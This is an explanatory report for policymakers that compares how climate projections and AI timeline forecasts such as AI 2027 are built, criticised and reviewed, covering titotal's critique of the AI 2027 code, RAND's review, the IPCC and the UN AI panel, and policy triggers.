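Publishing a climate projection can change how much carbon dioxide people emit, but not how much each tonne warms the planet. Emissions are an input to the model, so the projection for each emissions pathway stays valid. An AI forecast doesn't separate people's decisions from the outcome in this way, because the date it predicts depends on what investors, companies and governments do, and they may read the forecast before they act.

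Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts can attract money and talent and so speed up development, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment or make governments complacent. Their example is Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry planned around this pace, and companies feared falling behind if they missed it. Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues note that a shared forecast can be useful because it helps companies and governments coordinate. But a trend that has held for years may have been regular partly because people believed in it.

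A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and in the same post called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Suppose there is a 50% chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, a 30% chance that governments impose a pause, and a 5% chance of the milestone if they do. The overall chance is:

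*0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%*

Quoting 50% as the chance of reaching the milestone leaves out the possibility of a pause. Telling a minister that the risk is only 36.5%, and that a pause is therefore less urgent, is a worse mistake, because the lower figure depends partly on assuming that ministers will act.

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and companies had already paused some work by then. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume only when confident it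 had additional safeguards.

These pauses were partial, and METR still estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A two-week pause at one company would probably move a forecast by two weeks at most, but an open-ended pause at several companies could move it by much more. An official therefore needs to know how long and how widespread a slowdown has to be before the forecast no longer applies.

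Before its November forecast, the AI Futures Project had published a scenario with a much clearer condition. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, so the ten-year delay is a goal for governments. It is neither a prediction nor an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

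### Questions for any scenario

An official can put the same three questions to a climate pathway and to a story about AI:

| Question | High pathway | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional on what? | Governments roll back climate policy, and warming does no economic damage | Companies keep racing through most of 2027, and a committee then votes to race on or slow down | The US and Chinese governments cooperate to delay superintelligence |
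| How likely? | No probability, but less likely than the middle pathways | 2027 was about the most likely year, but the writers gave some details 10% to 20% | No forecast, though the writers find it plausible enough to aim for |
| Compared with which alternatives? | Six other pathways, run through the same models | A second ending, but no version with a later date | Superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't act |

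AI scenarios do worst on the last question. Climate researchers can estimate how much warming a policy would avoid because they run the High and Low pathways through the same models and compare the results. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking AI forecasters for the same kind of comparison, such as how the dates would change with less investment or with an international agreement. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030 can't tell whether restricting chip exports would reduce that to 19% or to 5%.

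## Sort technical criticism from contrarian attack

An official who consults a climate model or an AI forecast will also hear from people who call it worthless. Some of them have found real faults, and others would object whatever the model showed. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Does the criticism address the model's actual equations, code or data?
- Does it allow for errors in the measurements?
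- Does the critic offer a model that does better?
- Does the criticism change when somebody answers it?

Suppose a neighbour looks at the spreadsheet a household uses to forecast its gas bill. If he points out that the bathroom window is open, he has found a missing term. If he complains that the forecast missed a bill of 12,000 kilowatt-hours by 150, he hasn't found a flaw, because the meter is accurate only to 2%, or 240 kilowatt-hours. He can be right about the window without a spreadsheet of his own, but he needs one, or some other evidence, if he claims to know that next winter's bill will be half as large.

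### A physicist reads the AI 2027 code

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the roughly 300 lines of code behind the *AI 2027* timeline forecast. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* objected to the shape of the main curve, its fit to past data, and differences between the code and the published description.

The forecasters had given a 45% chance to a curve in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take no more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by early 2029, and the starting point hardly matters. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, AI gets there in 37 months starting from 15 minutes, the figure the forecasters used, and in 45 months starting from 15 *nanoseconds*.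 A Reddit user who put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation still got mid-2026 as the most likely date.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on what AI can already do and not on the date. By that rule, a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to double, and AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer to the objection about nanosecond horizons, but it doesn't justify the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

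The original model used exactly 10% in every run, although the forecast date depends heavily on that number. Lifland had replaced it with a range by the time titotal published. He later estimated how much easier long doublings are than short ones, without checking what his answers implied for the curve. One comparison implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effective compute than the last, and another implied 30%. He doesn't consider these estimates strong evidence.

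titotal also showed how little the past data settle. METR had published only 11 measurements, and two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted them about equally well. By 2030 one curve had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when AI would become a superhuman coder. The answer also depends on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, which Lifland put at ten years and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks:

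| Assumption about time horizons | Date if six weeks is enough | Date if it takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* model's accelerating curve, Jurkovic's middle settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
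| Progress levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. Mid-2026 has passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the top two rows, and METR's later results have stayed closer to the fast pace than to the long-run trend. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

### Code that differed from the description

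The forecasters preferred a second version of their model, which began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR compares AI with human experts. Their description of it showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which put the date when AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve and instead used a range that each forecaster had entered himself. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

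The forecasters reply that they gave their own ranges and a reason for departing from the curve in the text, but they agree that the text was unclear and have changed it. titotal first accused them of omitting the ranges, but withdrew the claim when they pointed to the table.

A chart on the *AI 2027* website was a worse problem. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had used it to argue that new AI systems were following their prediction, but the chart didn't come from the forecast model. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The forecasters apologised and later found another bug in the chart themselves. They add that the model's own central curve was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked like even stronger support. That may be so, but readers who compared new data with the chart weren't testing the model's curve.

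titotal's most useful finding came from running the model backwards. The code implied that AI in 2022 had multiplied the speed of research by about 0.6, as if researchers would have been faster without it. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30% between 2022 and 2024.

The cause was the way the code filled in the years between the present speed-up, about 1.1, and the 8.5 that Lifland expected from a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the published code gave:

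*√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06*

The forecasters had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives:

*1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87*

The bug therefore made the model greatly overestimate how much AI would help in the years before full automation of coding. Fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. The forecasters admit that they would have caught the bug if they had run the model backwards before publishing.

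The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After they fixed all the faults the two had found and a few they had found themselves, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters maintain that the model wasn't "bad", because 30% is still a serious possibility. An official who had planned around the earlier median could reasonably have judged it more harshly.

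In December 2025, the AI Futures Project itself reported another fault, the assumption that software progress never gets harder. If each doubling of software slowed progress by a typical 16%, four doublings would cancel a twofold speed-up unless research effort kept growing.

### Whether a critic owes a better model

titotal's critique does well on three of the four questions. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised it for sharing its code and letting the forecasters check it before publication. But titotal refused to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that one would also be shaky and would "only cement overconfidence".

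Lifland answers that nobody can avoid having a forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades, has to act as if advanced AI were near or far. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming it is far. He would rather use a flawed model and adjust it than rely on intuition alone.

This is a reason to make a forecast, not to trust a particular one. titotal's main complaint was that people were basing life decisions on an untested model. Both sides advise plans that would work under very different dates, but they disagree about which dates to include. The forecasters say the plans must allow for AI arriving within a few years. titotal gave no probability for that, which makes the advice hard to apply when preparing for an early date costs money.

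Because the code was public, others could check the model themselves. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply broadly sympathetic to titotal, describes an earlier attempt to run the simulation with the chance of accelerating growth set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious. A ministry's analyst could do the same in an afternoon.

### Two critics of Biological Anchors

Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's model is harder to sort. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations in which he also wrote the lines for Moravec and Open Philanthropy. His version of Open Philanthropy assumes that developers will build human-level AI with the methods of the time. Karnofsky replied by quoting Cotra's report, which has a section on what happens if they don't. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the probability for dates as early as 2025, when data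 and testing might hold developers up, and to underestimate it for dates as late as 2075.

So part of the criticism targeted an assumption Cotra hadn't made, but other parts did address the model. Yudkowsky doubted that the quantities in it, such as the number of examples needed to train each parameter, would apply to the first successful design, which might contain a large component that wasn't a neural network. He also expected a GPT system scaled up to the size of a brain to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has trained exactly the system he described, but very similar systems have gone far beyond GPT-4, so this expectation looks wrong.

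He offered no model of his own. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) found few numbers from him beyond an even bet on 2030, which he hadn't made entirely seriously.

Yudkowsky suspected that adjustable settings had produced a conventional answer of thirty years. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* partly answers him. In it, Karnofsky gave his own median as about forty years and said he knew several people who had used the same analysis to reach fifteen or less. The method therefore doesn't always lead to thirty, but the date depends heavily on the reader's own judgments.

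*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* (2022) criticized the model's structure more directly. Lin doubted that the AI designs of that year would scale up to human-level ability, and she questioned the use of natural selection to set an upper limit on the computation needed. Cotra had reasoned that about 10⁴¹ calculations would be enough to repeat evolution's search for intelligence. But evolution varied genomes in a physical world, while a programmer would first have to choose a set of possible designs that includes an intelligent one and that a computer can search efficiently. Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify such a set, and if she is right, 10⁴¹ calculations might not be enough.

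One reader of *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, a forum post of Lin's work, called the critique important and disagreed with it, but admitted to not knowing how to respond. Alexander's retrospective partly answers it, because most of the assumptions that Cotra's contemporaries challenged have held up. That weakens Lin's doubts about scaling but doesn't resolve her point about evolution, because nobody has tried such an evolutionary search. Karnofsky's argument that AI is unlikely to take longer than a century relies on the evolution anchor.

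### Probabilities without a basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a more general objection in 2024. They argued that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of similar houses, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and physics. For human extinction by AI there are no similar past cases and no theory to calculate from, so an estimate only expresses somebody's opinion as a number.

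They also doubted that a good record on ordinary questions proves skill with rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives every rare disaster a 1% chance and another gives 0.1%. If none of the disasters happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by:

*(0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ*

It takes about 330 questions to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1, and nobody has that many comparable cases.

This criticism is about the lack of evidence behind the estimates, so it doesn't address any model's code and doesn't need to. It applies more to the late stages of takeoff, where there is nothing to measure yet, than to timeline models, which also forecast things somebody will soon measure, such as next year's time horizons.

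One reply is that governments prepare for disasters without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues, who thank Narayanan for feedback on their report, point out that defence planners develop options for a war over Taiwan even if they think it improbable. Sarma and colleagues would likewise use AI forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for. Their position is close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who also favoured policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. The two sides differ over restrictions that only a high probability could justify, such as a long halt to AI development. For those, the critics ask for evidence that forecasters don't yet have. Lifland answers that refusing to estimate is also a choice, but this doesn't supply the evidence.

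### Satellites and climate models

Critics of climate models have published technical papers too. In 2007 David Douglass, John Christy and two colleagues compared 22 models with satellite and balloon measurements of the air over the tropics, and concluded that the models were inconsistent with the observations. Their test allowed the observed trend to differ from the models' average by:

*2 × spread between models ÷ √(number of models − 1)*

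If the models' trends have a typical spread of 0.1 °C per decade, the allowance is 0.2 ÷ √21, or 0.044 °C per decade. This reflects only how well we know the models' average. The real climate is a single case with its own natural swings, so even if the models were perfect, it would differ from their average by about as much as they differ from one another, and would fail this test about two times in three. Adding models also shrinks the allowance, and with enough of them nearly any observation would fail.

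Ben Santer and colleagues pointed this out in 2008. When they also allowed for natural variability in the measured trend, the serious conflict disappeared. Later work found that the modellers' inputs for the years after 2000 had left out several small volcanic eruptions and an unusually quiet sun, both of which cooled the planet slightly. Anyone who ignores these omissions blames the model for an error in its inputs, as does anyone who judges Hansen's Scenario B only by its temperatures.

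Christy showed Congress a similar comparison in 2016. Gavin Schmidt objected that the chart left out the uncertainty in the measurements and lined up all the curves at the start of the record, which made them appear to diverge more.

The critics still had a fair point, because these errors explain only part of the gap between the models and the satellites in the tropics. Christy has also revised his results in response to criticism. In 2005 other researchers found a mistake in how he and Roy Spencer corrected their satellite record for orbital drift. The two accepted the finding, and their warming trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade.

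### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a review of climate science by five authors, including Christy, Spencer and the economist Ross McKitrick. They wrote that climate models tend to predict too much warming, that researchers had assumed implausibly high emissions, and that carbon dioxide would do less economic damage than commonly believed. In September more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a rebuttal of over 400 pages. They accused the group of cherry-picking evidence and misrepresenting the studies it cited.

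The group used a chart from the supplement to Hausfather's study of past projections to show that early modellers assumed too much carbon dioxide. Hausfather objected that it had left out the study's main finding, that the models did well. A critic who cites the error in forcing but omits the correction for it is using only half of the test.

The group was right that some studies relied on implausibly high emissions and that some of the latest models project too much warming. But climate scientists had reported these problems first and had begun to correct for them, as the IPCC did for those models in 2021.

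### A tested record and a missing one

Someone who claims that climate models greatly exaggerate warming has to explain why past projections came out well. Forcing has grown by roughly 0.4 watts per square metre a decade, and doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7. If the planet warmed only 0.8 °C by the time carbon dioxide doubled, it would be warming by 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 3.7, or 0.09 °C per decade. It has warmed more than twice as fast. The critic also has to explain why the planet cooled after the Pinatubo eruption and why the stratosphere has cooled while the surface warmed. Finding an error in a model's cloud formula wouldn't explain any of these observations.

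Critics of AI timeline models can often point out that the models have no record of successful predictions like that of climate models. That criticism is legitimate, but it doesn't show that AI will develop slowly. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was faster than almost every run of the AI Futures Model. An official who hears that a model is untested should therefore widen the range of dates in both directions.

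Some writers have nonetheless likened AI sceptics to climate deniers. In 2021 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous, compared scepticism about AI risk to other kinds of scepticism about science. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, warned in 2018 that AI companies could fund doubt about superintelligence, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had funded doubt about the harms of their products. But he judged that most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest debate.

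The main objection to the word "denier" is that it implies there are established findings to deny. Climate science has them, but AI forecasting has several models that disagree, and the builders of the best-known one found that it was wrong by years. titotal also accepts that AI is hard to predict in either direction, whereas a denier usually claims to know that nothing much will happen. The comparison would be fairer for someone who rejected METR's measurements without examining them.

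People on every side argue about motives. One comment on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* discusses whether titotal put the word "bad" in the title to lower the standing of *AI 2027*. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* claims that Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI timelines were badly derived and controlled funding. Even if these charges are true, the interpolation bug is still an error and Lin's question about evolution is still open.

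Funding can be a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is right. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined the global warming projections that Exxon scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Exxon spent years publicly casting doubt on climate models, but its own scientists had projected warming of about 0.2 °C per decade, and most of their projections proved accurate.

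## Ask who reviewed the model before policymakers used it

titotal found the faults in the *AI 2027* code two months after the scenario came out, when officials could already have read it. A climate projection usually meets its critics earlier, because journal reviewers, other modelling centres and the IPCC all examine it before it reaches a minister. AI forecasts mostly skip these stages, so an official has to ask who has checked a forecast and what faults they could have found.

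### How a climate result reaches a minister

Climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, is estimated at about 3 °C. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues published a review they had begun planning in 2015, covering evidence from clouds, measured warming and ancient climates. They gave a 66% chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. The IPCC weighed this paper against others and settled on a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. In August 2021 governments approved that range, and a best estimate of 3 °C, for the IPCC's summary for policymakers. The 2013 summary gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and no best estimate.

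The IPCC assesses published research and does none itself. Governments and scientific organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC chose 234 of them for its 2021 report on the physical science. They worked unpaid for about three years and cited more than 14,000 papers. They sent a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments, then asked governments to comment again on the summary. Reviewers returned about 78,000 comments, and the authors had to answer each one in writing. Government delegates then spent two weeks going through the summary line by line with the authors. Every sentence needed the consent of all the governments, but the authors could refuse wording that contradicted the chapters.

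| Stage | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Journal review | Faults that two or three specialists can see by reading the paper | Several months, and reviewers rarely rerun the model |
| Model comparison | Results that only one model produces | About five years, for the sixth round, from the published design to the IPCC's report |
| IPCC author team | Papers and models that conflict with other evidence, such as the models that warmed too much | Three years of work by hundreds of scientists |
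| Expert and government review | Claims that outsiders can challenge | Two full drafts and tens of thousands of replies |
| Line-by-line approval | Sentences that a minister could misread | Two weeks of negotiation, and sometimes the loss of text that governments dislike |

IPCC authors also have to use fixed words for probabilities. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. They use other terms, such as "low confidence," to rate the evidence.

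AI forecasters use words like "likely" without giving them fixed probabilities. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027. A forecaster could use that word to mean a 51% chance, but a minister used to IPCC reports would take it to mean at least 66%.

The IPCC's checks can fail to keep errors out of its reports. Its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The authors had taken this from a campaign group's report, which relied on a magazine article. Reviewers questioned the claim, but the authors didn't follow up. The IPCC withdrew it in 2010, and an outside inquiry that year recommended a stronger role for the editors who check that authors respond to reviewers' comments.

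Bargaining over the summary also has drawbacks. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence about an "appreciable" human influence on climate, and after long argument the delegates settled on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, the economist Robert Stavins complained that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. The full chapters stayed as the authors had written them. But governments cannot easily dismiss a summary that their own delegates approved.

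The process is slow, but climate sensitivity doesn't change in the meantime. A minister who still used the 2013 range in 2020 had a wider range than necessary, but it contained the later estimate.

### From a website to the vice-president

*AI 2027* seems to have reached Vice-President JD Vance within seven weeks of its publication. The Guardian reported that he appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview when he discussed the AI race with China, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Vance didn't name the scenario, but he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper of a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had appeared there the week before. That is good evidence that Vance had read the scenario, but no evidence that it changed a decision.

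Experts had commented on the scenario before publication, but titotal's critique did not appear until June. Vance therefore read the scenario before anyone had published a thorough check of the model that accompanied it.

A paper from September 2026 had far more eminent authors, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises their argument and urges heads of government to prepare. On 28 September, the headlines of Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and Stan (2026), *The window for action may close*, carried the same warning.

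An author's reputation doesn't validate a paper's numbers. GovAI cites Anthropic's index of automated research, whose ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The company scientists who signed the paper may know more about such data than anyone outside those companies, but they work for firms that the proposed rules would affect. They signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper.

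The paper's summary also compares the few thousand people who now do leading AI research with the equivalent of millions that automation could add. A reviewer would ask how much faster research would go. In the growth equation from takeoff models, with the exponent *p* at 0.3, a thousandfold increase in researchers gives:

*1,000^0.3 = 8 times the pace*

A chip shortage could make the gain much smaller. InfoCom reports that the authors acknowledge limits such as scarce hardware and diminishing returns. GovAI writes that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop "could" overcome them, but an official can't tell whether "could" means a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

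The AI Futures Project's November forecast had even less review. Lifland and colleagues say they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions, and ask readers for corrections.

Their haste is understandable, because if they expect the milestone around the middle of 2027, a three-month review would take more than a third of the time left. They also used several simple methods, so one bug is less likely to overturn the result. But the faults in the *AI 2027* model show how far errors can move a date, and in November the same team combined its forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause.

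### What RAND's review covers

RAND's review of AI forecasting is the fullest that a policy institute has published. Sarma and colleagues rate six signals by how consistent and independent the evidence for them is:

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power alone doesn't guarantee ability |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
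| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and participants are a biased group |
| Scaling laws | Medium | They may break when methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to inputs |
| Economic effects | Low | Experts disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The high ratings for computing power and investment seem right, because analysts can count chips and spending. The high rating for forecasts moving earlier looks too generous. RAND bases it on agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models, which it treats as independent, but the main models share inputs and build on the same earlier models, and survey respondents can read them. Sarma and colleagues also explain that the rating doesn't measure accuracy, so a signal rated "high" could still point to the wrong decade.

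They want outsiders to challenge the assumptions of influential models, publish how the results change with each input, and compare predictions with events. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. In one case they cite, OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its results.

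RAND's own method raises a similar question. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies whose prospects the report assesses, wrote most of the text from outlines by the lead researcher. RAND is unusually candid about the process. Its researchers found and corrected wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that don't exist. Each of the four authors then checked every reference, and the report went through RAND's usual quality review. They saw no sign that the errors favoured one conclusion, though they acknowledge that the models could share blind spots.

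Sarma and colleagues don't claim to have done the validation they recommend. They read the literature on the models and didn't rerun them.

### International bodies for AI

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the UK commissioned after its 2023 summit on AI safety. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a panel representing thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advises the chair. The panel comments on the drafts but doesn't approve them line by line.

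The first full edition came out in January 2025. By November its writers had issued two updates because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report, and a second edition appeared in February 2026 (Sarma and colleagues). The writers' personal judgements can go out of date just as quickly. Around the turn of the year one of them, Malcolm Murray, said that many people had moved their forecast dates later because AI's performance was so uneven, according to Antena 3. By April the best-known forecasters had moved theirs earlier again.

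In early 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead described four scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its present pace or accelerates. It judged all four plausible. Planners can use the scenarios to prepare for each case, but a minister who can make only one preparation can't use them to decide which to choose.

The UN now has a body that resembles the IPCC more closely. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which published a preliminary report that July, only five months after its members were appointed (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

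| Body | Who writes | What governments can do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Hundreds of unpaid scientists | Nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | About every six to eight years |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under one chair | Advise the chair | Yearly, with updates |
| UN panel on AI | 40 experts | Appoint the members, with no approval of the findings | Yearly, with shorter briefs |
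| RAND | Four researchers, with language models | Nothing | Once |

The UN panel mainly warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also describes an evidence dilemma for policymakers, because by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. On timelines, the panel adds little to METR's work. It notes that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months, and infers that AI agents will soon finish tasks that take programmers days or weeks. A minister needs to know which doubling time to use, because the wait for the one-working-year milestone in the earlier example is 38 months at one end of the range and 66 at the other. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it can't assess much of the arms race in *AI 2027*.

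Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at a Swedish university, argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel hasn't shown how it reaches conclusions or manages conflicts of interest. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund) but not the amounts they gave. It asks members to disclose their interests but hasn't published the disclosures. The critics also say it claims a "broad consensus" where 40 experts from different fields must have disagreed. They would like it to publish competing views with calibrated terms for uncertainty, as the IPCC does.

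They also ask whether governments filter the panel's text. The United Nations says it doesn't review or approve the findings, which partly answers this, but governments do appoint the members. Tucker and colleagues regard line-by-line government approval as the IPCC's most serious independence problem, so the UN panel may be more independent than the IPCC in this respect. Their charge that the panel relies on developers' own evidence is harder to answer. METR isn't a developer, but it needs developers' cooperation to test their newest systems.

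The Carnegie Endowment (2024) anticipated the choice between speed and legitimacy and proposed two processes. The UN would produce broad reports over several years, and independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year in more technical depth. Two processes now exist, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, but they are not independent. Bengio leads or co-leads both and signed the September paper, and the panel cites the report's evidence dilemma. Agreement among the panel, the report and the paper is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviews would be.

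The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* contains a compromise on government approval. Working groups would report twice a year and publish their drafts as soon as they agreed on them. An advisory council could add footnotes with dissenting opinions to the annual report, so a government that disliked a finding could record its objection without deleting the sentence.

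### A slow review or a quarterly forecast

The case against an IPCC for AI forecasts is that the evidence would be out of date before anyone approved the summary. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows during a review by:

*growth = 2^(months of review ÷ 4)*

In 2021, the IPCC approved its report six months after its deadline for new papers. An AI time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 2.8-fold in that time, and eightfold in a year. RAND's review shows how quickly such assessments can become outdated. Sarma and colleagues described leading AI systems as well below expert level on FrontierMath in early 2026. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated.

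Skipping review is worse than waiting for it when the error it would catch is larger than the delay. titotal needed about two months to find faults that had moved a median forecast by more than two years. A few outsiders, rather than 234 authors, could do a check of that kind in a few weeks by rerunning the code, running it backwards over past years and varying each guessed input.

Climate scientists already update their estimates between full reviews. The IPCC reviews the methods every few years, and Forster and colleagues apply much the same methods to new measurements every year. Journal reviewers therefore don't have to reopen every question about method, and readers get new estimates within months.

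AI forecasters could copy this by having outsiders review a model's structure and code once, then changing only its inputs each quarter. But the AI Futures Project also keeps changing its methods, adding two in August and several more in November. Such changes are reasonable when a model has just failed, but the team would need to publish the reviewed model's forecast beside the new one. Officials could then see how much of the change in the forecast came from new data and how much from a method that no outsider had checked.

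### Plans with triggers

RAND's answer to uncertain dates is to prepare plans first and decide later when to use them. According to Sarma and colleagues, the right moment to act depends on the kind of policy:

| Policy | When to act | What to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system shows a dangerous ability, before its release | Assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, and build the capacity to test systems |
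| Research, computing and training of specialists | Continuously, whatever the forecast | Avoid stopping and starting |
| Jobs and unemployment insurance | When economic effects appear | Pass the laws and set aside the money |

They also give the argument against preparing for early dates. Money spent on a distant risk is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may hamper defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the research that such rules prevent. RAND therefore prefers measures that help on any timeline, such as technical staff in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. The triggers matter for measures that make sense only if advanced AI is near.

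RAND's two suggested triggers, AI completing software projects of several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research, are harder to observe than they sound. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, and two weeks of work is 80 hours. Redwood Research expects AI to reach time horizons of years on easily checked tasks by the end of 2026, so whether the first trigger had been met would depend on the kind of project chosen.

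The second trigger may be very close. Anthropic's figure for automated research rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If it kept rising by 5 percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in January 2027. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two figures, it would have passed 50% in October 2026. The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. But Anthropic staff told METR that AI rarely works on its own, so an outside assessor might put the share much lower than Anthropic's models do. A usable trigger therefore has to define the share and name who measures it.

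Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" that would commit a government to a response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy barely changed. People dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and nobody can foresee the circumstances in which that will happen. The warning is compatible with Sarma and colleagues' call for explicit triggers if a trigger requires officials to reconsider the plan by a fixed date but lets them choose the response.

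Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of its research pace because of AI, and its private estimate was just below that. A government whose trigger was also a doubling would still be arguing over whether the company had reached it. If reopening a plan takes a few weeks of officials' time, it is better to set the trigger at 1.5 times and accept some false alarms.

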